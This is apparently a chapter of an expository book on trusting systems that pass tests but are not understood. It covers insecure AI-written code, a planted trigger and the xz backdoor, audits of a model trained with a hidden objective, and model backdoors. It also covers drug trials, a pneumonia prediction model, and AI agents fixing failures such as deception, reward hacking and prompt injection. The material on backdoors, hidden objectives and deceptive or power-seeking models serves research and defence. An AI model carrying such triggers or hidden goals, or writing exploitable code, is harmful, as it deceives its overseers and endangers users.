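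He was talking about the patterns, whose physics is well known. The equations for electromagnetic fields apply to every pattern, so an engineer can check a finished design with a full simulation that does not use the neural network. She can also vary the dimensions slightly to see whether the design would tolerate small manufacturing errors. Thompson and Layzell could not check the first circuit this way, because their simulation left out the effect that made it work. The Princeton designs can still fail if the real chip differs from the simulated one, so engineers need to measure finished chips.

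## Insecure code and hidden triggers that ordinary tests do not reach

Thompson's first circuit failed when the laboratory became too warm or too cold. Software on the internet also faces attackers who look for conditions that make it fail and deliberately create them. A program can do everything its users want and still let an attacker read private files. Ordinary tests rarely reveal such a flaw because they check that intended features work, and security requires ruling out any harmful behavior the program might also allow.

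### A download function that passes its tests

Suppose an online shop asks an AI for a function that lets customers download their invoices. The invoices are all in one folder, and the AI returns two lines of code:

```
def download(name):
    return open("/srv/shop/invoices/" + name, "rb").read()
```

The function puts the folder's name in front of the file name the customer sends, opens that file and returns its contents. It passes all the tests the shop's programmer tries, which cover short names, long names, names with spaces and a very large file. It also correctly returns an error when she asks for an invoice that doesn't exist.

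Legitimate downloads would not expose the fault in this function, but a request for `../customers.csv` does. In a file path, two dots mean the folder one level up, so the function opens `/srv/shop/customers.csv` and sends the shop's customer list to whoever made the request.

The flaw is also easy to repair badly. The programmer might reject names that begin with two dots, but `old/../../customers.csv` gets past that check if the invoice folder has a subfolder called `old`. She might instead work out the full path and check that it begins with `/srv/shop/invoices`. That stops both attacks but still allows files from a neighbouring folder called `/srv/shop/invoices-internal`. Each repair passes a test that repeats the attack it was written to stop.

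She needs to require that no name can produce a file from outside the folder. The rule of three is little help here, because even if only one name in a trillion were dangerous, an attacker who knew it would send it.

She could also run the function under an account that is allowed to read only the invoice folder. The operating system would then enforce the rule whatever the code did. This would not fix a second fault, which lets any customer download any other customer's invoice. The shop never told the AI who may read which invoices, and neither the tests nor the restricted account would reveal the omission.

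### How often working code is secure

Researchers measure this problem by testing whether a program works and whether known kinds of attack succeed against it. BaxBench, a benchmark from 2025, contains 392 tasks in which a model writes the part of a web application that runs on the server. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, produced working programs for 62 per cent of the tasks. On average, attacks succeeded against about half of each model's working programs.

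Programmers more often ask an AI to extend software that already exists. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* with a benchmark called SusVibes. They searched the history of open-source Python projects for features that a human programmer had written insecurely and somebody had later fixed. They removed each feature and asked an agent to write it again from a description that did not mention the weakness. The 186 tasks cover 79 types of weakness, and the reference solutions average 175 lines.

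Zhao and colleagues tested four models with three agent frameworks, the software that lets a model read files and run commands. The combination that solved the most tasks used Claude 4 Sonnet. Its code worked for 57 per cent of the tasks but was both working and secure for only 11.8 per cent, so about four in five of its working solutions were insecure.

One of these solutions was a function that checks a user's password in Django, a popular tool for building websites. Some accounts have no usable password, and for those the secure version performs a dummy check so that every login attempt takes about the same time. The agent's version rejected these attempts immediately, so an attacker who timed the replies could work out which usernames existed. A test that compares only outputs cannot detect this flaw, because the agent's version gave the right answer in every case.

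Newer models do better. Endor Labs, which sells security software, has tested them on its own version of the SusVibes tasks. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) gives results for three Anthropic models, and a second post by Compagna (2026) adds OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The last column is the share of working solutions that were also secure.

| Model | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working |
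|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet (Zhao and colleagues) | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

The first row is only roughly comparable with the others because Endor Labs leaves out some tasks whose security tests are too strict. Judging by the last three rows, the most recent progress seems to have come from solving more tasks. The share of working solutions that are secure has stayed a little above 40%.

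Endor Labs also tries to exclude fixes that a model remembers from its training data. The evidence in *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) includes long comments that a model reproduced word for word from the real fix. With Anthropic's agent framework, Claude Opus 4.8's secure score fell from 23.5 to 14.5 per cent after Endor Labs searched for such cases and corrected some scoring errors. A remembered fix is as secure as a new one, but a model cannot recall a fix for new software because none exists yet.

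*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar gap in seven programming languages. It turned each of 150 real vulnerabilities into three tasks, in which an agent had to write a function, a whole file or a large part of the project. Six agents produced working code for between 73.6 and 91.3 per cent of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 did best on security, with code that both worked and was secure for 25.1 per cent of the tasks. Agents hardly ever succeeded where security depended on a policy that the description left out, such as the shop's rule about who may read an invoice. They could not ask about the policy, as a human programmer could have, because Wu and colleagues had switched off their means of asking questions.

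Both SusVibes and the benchmark by Wu and colleagues start from places where somebody had already made a mistake, so these figures don't mean that most AI-written programs are insecure. The original human code would score zero on SusVibes, because every task comes from a feature whose first version fails the security tests. The results show, however, that passing functional tests is weak evidence of security where mistakes are likely.

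### Warnings, attacks and AI reviewers

When Zhao and colleagues told Claude 4 Sonnet which type of weakness to avoid in each task, the share of secure solutions rose only from 11.8 to 15.1 per cent. They also had the agent choose the likely weaknesses from a list before it began. It chose about seven per task, although usually only one applied, and still missed the right one at least a third of the time. The secure share rose to 14.5 per cent, but the share of working solutions fell from 57 to 50 per cent.

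Security tests find many of the remaining faults, but they need as much care as any other test. Wu and colleagues found that many existing tests for the vulnerabilities they studied looked for particular text in the source code, so a program could sometimes pass because of its comments. They replaced these with tests that attack the running program. To check the new tests, they pasted the lines of each real fix into the vulnerable code as comments and confirmed that it still failed.

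Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) point out in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* that even good attacks give only an upper limit on security, because a program that withstands them may be vulnerable to another attack. The true shares of secure programs in the table may therefore be lower.

An AI can also search finished code for vulnerabilities, and it seems better at finding them than at avoiding them. Sun and colleagues gave agents 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. Both tasks in a pair asked for the same code, but similar code elsewhere in the project was more secure in one than in the other. The agents tended to copy what they found, and the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower in the projects with the less secure code. Yet when asked to review their own vulnerable code for bugs, the agents identified the vulnerability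 in 69.9 per cent of cases.

A separate review is therefore worth having, though it still lets through a considerable amount of insecure code. Suppose an AI writes 100 working features and 57 of them are insecure, about the rate for Fable 5.1. A reviewer that catches 70 per cent of the insecure ones rejects 40 and passes 17, along with the 43 secure ones. More than a quarter of the 60 features that pass are then insecure. This estimate combines rates from different tasks and assumes the reviewer never rejects secure code. A second review by the same model would probably miss many of the same 17.

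People can read what the AI reviewer lets through, but that is expensive. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, estimates that human review of the patches from the Fable 5.1 test would cost about $7,800. According to Compagna, the model had written them for $672. Endor Labs has an interest in making review look expensive, but whatever the exact figures, a reviewer has to read every patch because she cannot tell in advance which ones are secure.

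### A trigger that only its maker knows

The fault in the invoice function was an accident, and an experienced attacker would probably try two dots within minutes. Someone who plants a fault deliberately can choose a trigger that nobody else would think of. Suppose a payment program approves any transfer whose 64-bit reference number has one particular value, whatever the balance. There are 2^64 possible values, about 1.84 × 10^19.

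A tester who tries a billion random numbers a second makes about 3.16 × 10^16 tests in a year. Her chance of hitting the right number is

3.16 × 10^16 / 1.84 × 10^19 ≈ 0.0017

or about 0.17 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance, she would have to continue for about 1,750 years. Each additional bit in the trigger doubles this time. A malicious programmer can also avoid the extreme values that fuzzing tools favour.

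After her year without a failure, the tester can correctly conclude from the rule of three that fewer than about 1 in 10^16 random numbers cause a failure. For an accidental fault, this would be excellent news, because no customer would be likely to encounter it. But the person who planted the fault knows which number triggers it and can use that number whenever he likes.

Reading the program may reveal in seconds what a year of testing would miss. Somewhere the code has to treat the special number differently, and a reader who comes across

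```
if reference == 7316204985517320946: approve()
```

will want to know why it is there. In a program of a million lines, however, somebody has to get as far as that line, and its author has every reason to disguise it.

Even a reader who finds the hidden code may be unable to tell which input sets it off. Most login systems store passwords only in a scrambled form, so reading the program and its stored data doesn't reveal them. A trigger can be stored the same way. The reader would still know that something is wrong, which is enough to reject the program, but she could not demonstrate the fault by running it.

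### Half a second in xz Utils

People wrote the code in the best-known recent case. In March 2024 the software developer Andres Freund discovered a backdoor (a hidden way into a system) in xz Utils, a widely used data compression package. Many versions of Linux load part of this package into the server program that lets people log in from other computers.

Freund found a backdoor in xz without looking for one. His announcement, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), describes a few odd symptoms on a development version of Debian Linux. Logins were using a lot of processor time. An attempt to log in with a nonexistent username took 0.8 seconds with the affected version of xz and 0.3 seconds without it. The server correctly refused the login both times, so a functional test would have passed.

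Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory errors, had earlier reported problems with the new version of xz, and the program had crashed on some computers, but nobody yet understood why. The next release included changes that supposedly fixed this. Freund later recognised these changes as attempts to work around side effects of the backdoor.

To find the cause of the delay, Freund recorded the steps the server took with the backdoor active and inactive, then followed the program from the point where the two recordings diverged. The hidden code had taken over a function that the server uses to check a person's key during login. It caused the delay by searching through the program's memory whenever the server started.

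The backdoor was hard to study. It stayed inactive under some debugging tools, and at first the delay disappeared when Freund started the server by hand. Part of the backdoor was only in the release files that Linux distributors download, so someone who read only the public source code would have missed that part.

When Freund published his warning, he did not yet know exactly what the backdoor allowed. Other researchers later found that only someone with a particular secret key could trigger it, so testers who lacked the key could have tried any number of logins without setting it off.

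Freund found the backdoor before most Linux distributions had included the affected versions in their stable releases. This was partly luck, since a faster backdoor might not have caught his attention. He investigated because of a measurement unrelated to security, and he found the cause because he could inspect the program and knew how to read it.

### Auditing a trained model

A suspected backdoor in a language model is harder to investigate because the model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, which an auditor cannot read the way Freund read the code of xz. The auditor can study the model's answers, look for patterns in its internal activity, and search its training data.

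In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much these kinds of access help. They trained a language model to have a hidden objective, then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective. The model had learned to do whatever it predicted reward models would score highly. Reward models score a language model's answers during training, and they favor odd features that users may not want. For example, the model put chocolate into recipes where it did not belong.

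The three teams that had the model's weights and training data identified the objective within days. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, failed. The successful teams questioned the model, searched the training data, and used sparse autoencoders, tools that split a network's internal activity into parts that people can try to interpret.

The result supports internal audits, but it comes from only four teams, and the fourth may have been less skilful or less lucky than the others. The successful teams had the weights and the training data, so the comparison does not show whether looking inside the model would have been enough on its own. Auditors of a new model may not have its training data, or a strong reason to think there is something to find.

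The hidden objective was also easier to observe than a secret trigger would be, because it affected many ordinary answers. Even the fourth team had a chance of noticing the chocolate. A model that misbehaves only when it receives one particular phrase may answer everything else normally, leaving an auditor who doesn't know the phrase with no strange behaviour to investigate.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that triggered behaviour can persist through further safety training.

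Better auditing tools may help, but under standard cryptographic assumptions, no audit can be guaranteed to find every backdoor in every model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under these assumptions, some backdoors are impossible to detect, in some cases even with full access to the model and its training data. The proof for full access covers only certain training methods, so it does not show that every backdoor in a language model is undetectable.

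*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) suggests that attackers also face limits. Kaneko considers attackers who can influence a model only by choosing the labels for some of its training examples. For the backdoor to work, the model has to learn from these examples which new inputs are triggers. A defender who has the complete model and just as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's own training will fail too. In tests on four language models, Kaneko found no working backdoor that the defender could not reconstruct.

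This is encouraging for a defender who has already collected examples of the trigger, perhaps after an attack, but it helps much less before the first attack, when she may have none. Kaneko notes that the result is about reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. It also does not apply to attackers who can change the weights directly or control the randomness in training, as in the 2022 proof.

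Someone who receives a trained model has good reason to ask for access to its weights and training data, because both can help her find problems that she would miss by testing its answers. But even if she finds none, the model may still have some, so her confidence in it has to depend partly on who trained it and who could have interfered with it.

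## Medicines and medical predictions accepted on trials

Doctors have long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. In 1949 the Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported that lithium calmed patients with mania. The Danish psychiatrist Mogens Schou compared lithium with a placebo, a dummy treatment, in a trial published in 1954, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved lithium for mania in 1970. Researchers are still unsure why it works, an example of what Zittrain calls intellectual debt.

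### What a randomized trial establishes

A doctor who compares patients who took a drug with patients who did not can easily misjudge its effect, because the groups may have differed from the start. For example, healthier patients may have been more likely to ask for the drug. A randomized trial assigns the drug by chance, so the groups differ only by chance in age, diet, genes and everything else, including factors nobody has thought of. If the treated group does better by more than chance can plausibly explain, the drug must be the cause.

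This argument says nothing about how the drug works. Like Freivalds' check on matrix products, it relies on random choices instead.

A trial measures a drug's average effect on the people who took part, compared with whatever the other group received. It covers only the outcomes the researchers recorded during the period they observed, so its conclusion is narrower than "the drug works and is safe".

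### Rofecoxib

Merck sold the painkiller rofecoxib under the name Vioxx, mainly for arthritis. Older painkillers such as naproxen block two forms of an enzyme called cyclooxygenase and can damage the stomach. Rofecoxib blocks only the second form, COX-2, and caused fewer stomach problems. The FDA approved it on 20 May 1999, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. More than 80 million people took it before Merck withdrew it in September 2004.

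Merck's application to the FDA was based on nine trials, none of which was designed to measure the risk to the heart. The trials were generally small and short, enrolled patients with a low risk of heart disease, and had no standard procedure for recording heart attacks and strokes.

Suppose a trial gives 1,000 people rofecoxib and 1,000 a placebo for twelve weeks. At the rates that a later trial found, about 3.5 people on the drug and 1.8 on the placebo would have a heart attack, a stroke or another problem caused by a blood clot. That difference would be too small to distinguish from chance. Over three years the numbers would be about 45 and 23. A short trial can therefore miss a harm that takes months to develop, or one that begins on the first day but affects few people.

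The first strong warning came from VIGOR, a larger trial that followed patients for about seven months on average. *NSAID Use Selectively Increases the Risk of Non-Fatal Myocardial Infarction* lists 18 non-fatal heart attacks among 4,047 patients on rofecoxib and 4 among 4,029 on naproxen. The FDA received the results in June 2000, but at first people attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart, as *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* recounts. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib was harmful or naproxen was protective. The dose of rofecoxib was also twice the maximum recommended for long-term use. A warning appeared on rofecoxib's label in April 2002.

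Knowing the mechanism did not tell researchers whether blocking COX-2 would raise or lower the risk of heart attacks either. COX-2 helps the body make prostacyclin, which keeps blood vessels open and discourages clots. Blocking it while leaving the other form of the enzyme alone could therefore encourage clots. But COX-2 also occurs in the fatty deposits that narrow arteries, so researchers thought that blocking it might prevent heart disease. Merck therefore had good reason to measure heart attacks carefully.

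The decisive trial, APPROVe, was designed to test whether rofecoxib prevents polyps in the bowel. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) report in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* that 2,586 patients received either 25 mg of rofecoxib a day or a placebo, for a planned three years. An outside committee that did not know which patients were taking rofecoxib decided which reported clotting problems were genuine. The trial stopped about two months early, and Merck withdrew the drug. The table gives the confirmed clotting problems per 100 patient-years (one patient-year is one person followed for a year).

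| Period | Rofecoxib | Placebo | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trial | 1.50 (46 events) | 0.78 (26 events) | 1.92 (1.19 to 3.11) |
| Months 0–18 | 1.33 (22 events) | 1.13 (20 events) | 1.18 (0.64 to 2.15) |
| Months 19–36 | 1.71 (24 events) | 0.38 (6 events) | 4.45 (1.77 to 13.32) |

The rofecoxib group contributed 48 per cent of the patient-years, so it would have had about 35 of the 72 events if the drug had made no difference. It had 46. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven, or more so, in fewer than one in a hundred trials.

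### The dispute over 18 months

Bresalier and colleagues wrote that the increased risk "became apparent" after 18 months and that the two groups had similar rates before then. Merck, which had paid for the trial, used this finding in court to argue that taking rofecoxib for a shorter time was safe. By the summer of 2006 the company faced more than 10,000 lawsuits, according to CNNMoney (2006).

The table is weak evidence for a safe period. The confidence interval for the first 18 months runs from 0.64 to 2.15, so the data are consistent with anything from a somewhat lower risk on rofecoxib to a doubled one. The gap in the later months arose largely because the placebo group's rate fell by two-thirds, while the rofecoxib group's rose by only about 30 per cent. The placebo group had just six late events, so some of that fall may have been luck.

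The trial also counted only events that occurred during treatment or within 14 days of the last dose. About 32 per cent of the rofecoxib group stopped early, compared with 25 per cent of the placebo group, most often because of a medical problem such as high blood pressure. If a patient stopped taking rofecoxib because her blood pressure rose and had a heart attack a month later, the main analysis did not count the heart attack. Two of the investigators later explained that including such events suggested that the risk began to rise within four to six months, according to HealthDay's *Journal Corrects Vioxx Article to Reflect Short Term Heart Risk*. There were too few events for this early difference to be statistically significant.

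In June 2006 the *New England Journal of Medicine* corrected the paper, which had misdescribed the statistical test behind the 18-month claim. *Medical Journal Issues Vioxx Study Correction* (Prakash, 2006) reports that the journal deleted two references to the delay and weakened two others. NEJM Clinician (2006) quotes the journal's statistical consultant, who found that nobody could conclude from the data that a shorter course was safe. Merck stood by its original results. CBS News' *Revised Study Reveals Vioxx Flaw* reports that the journal's editor, Jeffrey Drazen, went further and said the actual harm had occurred much earlier than 18 months.

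The final analysis followed most participants for at least a year after they stopped treatment. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008) reports heart attacks, strokes and deaths from related or unknown causes in 59 people who had taken rofecoxib and 34 who had taken the placebo. The ratio between the groups did not change much over time, which is consistent with a risk that begins early and may persist for a year after treatment ends. The trial was too small to show when the risk began, but it gives no good reason to believe that the first 18 months of treatment were safe.

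### Diethylstilbestrol and the daughters

A longer trial would have exposed the danger of rofecoxib sooner, but diethylstilbestrol (DES) harmed people whom the trials were not following. Doctors began giving this synthetic hormone to pregnant women in the 1940s to prevent miscarriage. They believed many miscarriages came from a shortage of the hormone progesterone, and studies in Boston seemed to show that DES corrected it. Herbst (2015), in *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Pregnancy Treatment*, notes that the laboratory tests in those studies later turned out not to measure progesterone.

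Four clinical trials in the early 1950s found no evidence that DES worked, according to *Adverse Outcomes in Women Exposed to Diethylstilbestrol* (2011). Its use declined, but many doctors apparently kept prescribing it through the 1960s. An estimated 2 to 4 million women in the United States took it during pregnancy. The trials had given doctors a good reason to stop prescribing it, whether or not anyone foresaw a particular harm, because a drug without a demonstrated benefit does not justify an unknown risk. That reason held even though defenders could point out that one trial, in Chicago, had tested healthy pregnant women, while the Boston doctors treated women with bleeding or earlier miscarriages.

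Babies exposed to DES in the womb looked normal at birth. In the late 1960s, doctors in Boston saw eight young women with clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina, a cancer that was rare even in older women. The patients were 15 to 22 years old, according to UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga*. Arthur Herbst and his colleagues compared each patient with four healthy women born at about the same time. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES, and none of the 32 other mothers had. The researchers published their findings in April 1971, and the FDA warned against using DES in pregnancy later that year.

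Herbst puts the risk of this cancer at about 1 in 1,000 exposed daughters, with an average age of 19 at diagnosis. By the rule of three, researchers would have to follow about 3,000 exposed daughters for decades to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. A trial that recorded miscarriages, births and the health of newborns could not have found the cancer, however many mothers took part.

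Herbst's study needed only eight patients because this cancer is so rare in young women that a few cases stood out. Rofecoxib caused heart attacks, which are common, so a doctor whose 70-year-old patient with arthritis has one sees nothing unusual, even if the drug caused it.

### Watching a drug after approval

In 1971 Herbst and a colleague also set up a register of these cancers, which had collected more than 700 cases by 2015. About two-thirds of the patients were known to have been exposed to DES, and the oldest of these was 62 at diagnosis. Researchers now knew whom to follow, so they could look for other problems too. Long-term studies found that exposed daughters had more premature births and a higher risk of breast cancer after 40.

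For most drugs, regulators rely heavily on doctors and patients to report suspected side effects. These reports can reveal rare and striking reactions, but people report fewer than one in ten serious reactions, according to an estimate that Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) cite in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*. The system is especially poor at detecting increases in common events such as heart attacks.

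Moslemzadeh and colleagues used old British medical records to ask how soon routine monitoring could have revealed rofecoxib's danger. They found 3,218 users of the drug who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure. In one analysis, they compared each patient's use of the drug in the three months before the event with the same patient's use in earlier three-month periods. This accounts for patient characteristics that don't change, such as genes. A clear association appeared in data from the first two years after launch, more than three years before the drug was withdrawn. When they compared these patients with similar users who had none of these events, the association took three years to appear.

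The earlier date is probably too optimistic. The comparison periods could fall before a patient's first prescription, and more people were taking rofecoxib as time went on, so use just before an event would tend to be higher even if the drug were harmless. The two methods also give different estimates of the effect over the whole period, an increase of 83 per cent in one and 18 per cent in the other. Moslemzadeh and colleagues knew which drug and which illnesses to examine, while a regulator in 2001 would have had to pick this signal out of many false ones.

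Still, the records are relevant to the dispute over 18 months. The second method found a 28 per cent higher risk among people who had taken rofecoxib continuously for three to six months. Researchers later pooled all 30 of Merck's placebo-controlled trials and found that the data available by June 2001 already showed a 35 per cent higher rate of deaths and clotting problems with rofecoxib than with placebo, at the edge of statistical significance. An earlier pooled analysis, which counted different outcomes, had found no significant increase.

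### The pneumonia model and the patients with asthma

Hospital records can also mislead an AI that learns from them, because the records show only what happened to patients under the treatment they received. In the mid-1990s, researchers in the United States tried to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. The researchers also tried a system that learned readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

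In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues explained the origin of the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Hospitals usually sent patients with both conditions straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population. The pattern was real, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have taken away the treatment that kept these patients alive.

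Suppose that 11 per cent of all the patients die, but only 5 per cent of those with asthma, because they go to intensive care. If they stayed at home, 25 per cent of them would die. A model trained on the records predicts 5 per cent for patients with asthma. The researchers then test it on held-out patients from the same hospitals. Those with asthma also went to intensive care and 5 per cent of them died, so the prediction looks excellent. A model that predicted 25 per cent would score worse, although that is the number the hospital needs. Testing on more held-out patients would only make the researchers more confident in the wrong number.

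Caruana and colleagues worked with 14,199 patients, of whom they used 9,847 to train models and 4,352 to test them. Their own model was accurate and also readable. It gives each patient a score

total = baseline + f1(age) + f2(asthma) + f3(temperature) + …

in which each term depends on one feature, or in a few cases on a pair of features. The probability of death is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

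A baseline of −2.197 corresponds to a probability of 10 per cent. A fever above 41.5 °C adds at least one point, which raises the probability to about 23 per cent or more. A doctor can compare a graph of each term with what she knows.

The graph for asthma showed a lower risk where a doctor would expect a higher one. The researchers could remove the term or redraw its graph so that asthma increased the risk. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk, perhaps for the same reason. Nobody had noticed these two effects in the original project. The graph for heart rate also looked odd, which led them to discover that the data had no recorded values between 40 and 120 beats per minute. The hospitals had apparently entered every normal rate as zero.

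Reading the model exposed the error but did not supply the right answer. With the asthma term removed, the model treats patients with asthma like everyone else, although their real risk at home is higher, and the records do not show how much higher. The researchers could not ethically find out by sending a random half of these patients home. Reading also works best for errors that look absurd. If intensive care had made a dangerous condition look only slightly dangerous, the graph would have pointed in the expected direction and a doctor might have accepted it.

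The neural networks of the 1990s had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The project's researchers knew how to correct it, but chose a simpler model for use with patients because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women may also have received more intensive care, and the networks may have learned to associate pregnancy with lower risk.

### Validation or readable models

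In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London drew nearly the opposite lesson from medicine, arguing that careful testing matters more than explanation because medical theories are so often wrong. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for decades on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that less extensive operations worked just as well. Many expected beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but in a trial, more of the people who took them developed cancer. DES also fits his argument, because a plausible story about hormones helped keep it in use after it had failed in trials. London concluded that preferring a simple model to a more accurate one can lead to deaths.

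His best answer to the asthma case is that the model correctly predicted deaths under existing care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a different decision without testing it for that purpose. Caruana partly agrees. In *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022), he says that the same model is good for a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments. But the people in the original project thought they were testing for the right purpose, and nobody realised otherwise until someone saw the asthma rule.

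In 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi and two colleagues made a related case for thorough validation, including tests on patients from other places. They recommended this instead of tools that try to explain an unreadable model's prediction afterwards, for example by highlighting the parts of an X-ray that influenced it. They criticised these tools because the highlighted area may contain both a tumour and a harmless shadow. The doctor cannot tell which one the model used, and may trust a wrong prediction because the picture looks sensible.

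The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin agrees that such explanations are unreliable. She argued in 2019 that if an explanation matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original. When the stakes are high, she recommends using models that people can read from the start. She also denies that these models are usually less accurate when the data consist of meaningful measurements such as age and blood pressure.

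The pneumonia results support her on that point. One standard measure of accuracy is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Caruana and colleagues' readable model scored 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests, a popular method that is hard to read. A hospital with data like these would have little reason to choose the unreadable model. Rudin's position is harder to apply to X-rays and other images, because a single pixel means nothing to a doctor. For images, London can fairly ask how many more missed tumours we should accept in order to have a readable model.

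### New hospitals, trials and regulators

Testing medical AI only on held-out data from the same source as its training data has not been enough. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues found that neural networks that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays often did worse on images from other hospitals. The networks could recognise which hospital an image came from, and this alone improved their predictions because pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested a widely used model from the software company Epic that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It missed about two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis and did much worse than Epic had reported.

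Testing at a new hospital catches errors that depend on local practices. It would not have caught the asthma error if the new hospital also sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, as most hospitals would.

A randomized trial of the model in use is a stronger test because it measures what happens to patients when doctors act on the predictions. The Swedish MASAI trial did this for breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each scan, as usual. In the other, an AI system sorted the scans by risk, and a single radiologist read most of them. Radiologists detected more cancers in the AI group, with 44 per cent fewer readings.

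Some tumours would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit. The researchers therefore also counted the cancers that appeared between one screening and the next, which took two more years. The results, published in 2026, were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The difference could be due to chance, but the results are good evidence that the AI group did no worse, and nobody had to explain how the system reads a scan. It will take much longer to establish whether fewer women die of breast cancer.

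Even a trial like this measures an average effect. If a hospital had tested the pneumonia model in one, better decisions about most patients could have hidden extra deaths among the few with asthma, unless the researchers had counted the asthma patients separately.

Regulators have mostly asked for evidence of performance. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance that advises makers of medical AI to test it on relevant groups of patients and to plan for monitoring it after sale. The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, but it does not require the models themselves to be readable. But US law exempts some software that advises doctors from FDA review if the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA kept this condition when it revised its guidance in January 2026. The exemption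 relies on doctors to catch errors like the asthma rule, although they may have only a few minutes with each patient.

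## Safety research written by AI agents

There may be no direct way to test a method for making AI systems safe, because what matters most is how a future system would act if it had the chance to do serious harm, and nobody can responsibly give it that chance. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, instead put models in invented situations, study weaker models or examine a model's internal activity, and then judge what the results imply for the system they are worried about. AI agents have begun to do some of this research, so people now have to decide whether to accept safety methods that no person devised.

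### Ten failures with a score

Some safety problems already have public benchmarks, which give an agent a number to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of agents to work on ten such problems. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and looked for training methods that would correct one kind of failure at a time in a small language model.

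| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | gives up a true answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | obeys a harmful request that somebody has disguised |
| Prompt injection | follows instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | takes covert or harmful steps for an advantage it does not need |
| Deception | states under pressure what it knows to be false |
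| Hallucination | makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | pursues a stand-in for the goal instead of what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | answers confidently when it does not know |

Four agents first surveyed the research on a failure. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent proposed a method, trained the model with it for about 30 minutes on one processor, and received a score that the other agents could also see. The agents could not train the model on a stronger model's answers, so any improvement had to come from the method.

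Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each one, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model whose score rises from 0.40 to 0.70 has closed half of a 0.60 gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Shares of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a geometric mean of 0.43. If the last share were zero, the geometric mean would be zero too, so an agent could not succeed by neglecting one benchmark.

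The agents never saw the test questions, and they did not know that each failure also had a held-out benchmark. On that benchmark, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The best methods also reduced the failures in almost all tests with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. These methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Using several benchmarks mattered, because methods that agents developed against only one did not carry over to other tests.

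### Agents against 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours, and together they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the researchers 20 per cent.

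The comparison favoured the agents because they could see a score and try again, while the researchers could not revise their ideas. First attempts also do badly under the geometric mean, since neglecting one benchmark reduces the score to zero. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check for side effects.

The agents' result was also the highest of roughly 150 scores. If 150 methods were equally good and chance variation in the scoring had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and do not treat the result as a direct contest. They propose that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods. Searching with an agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid the researchers.

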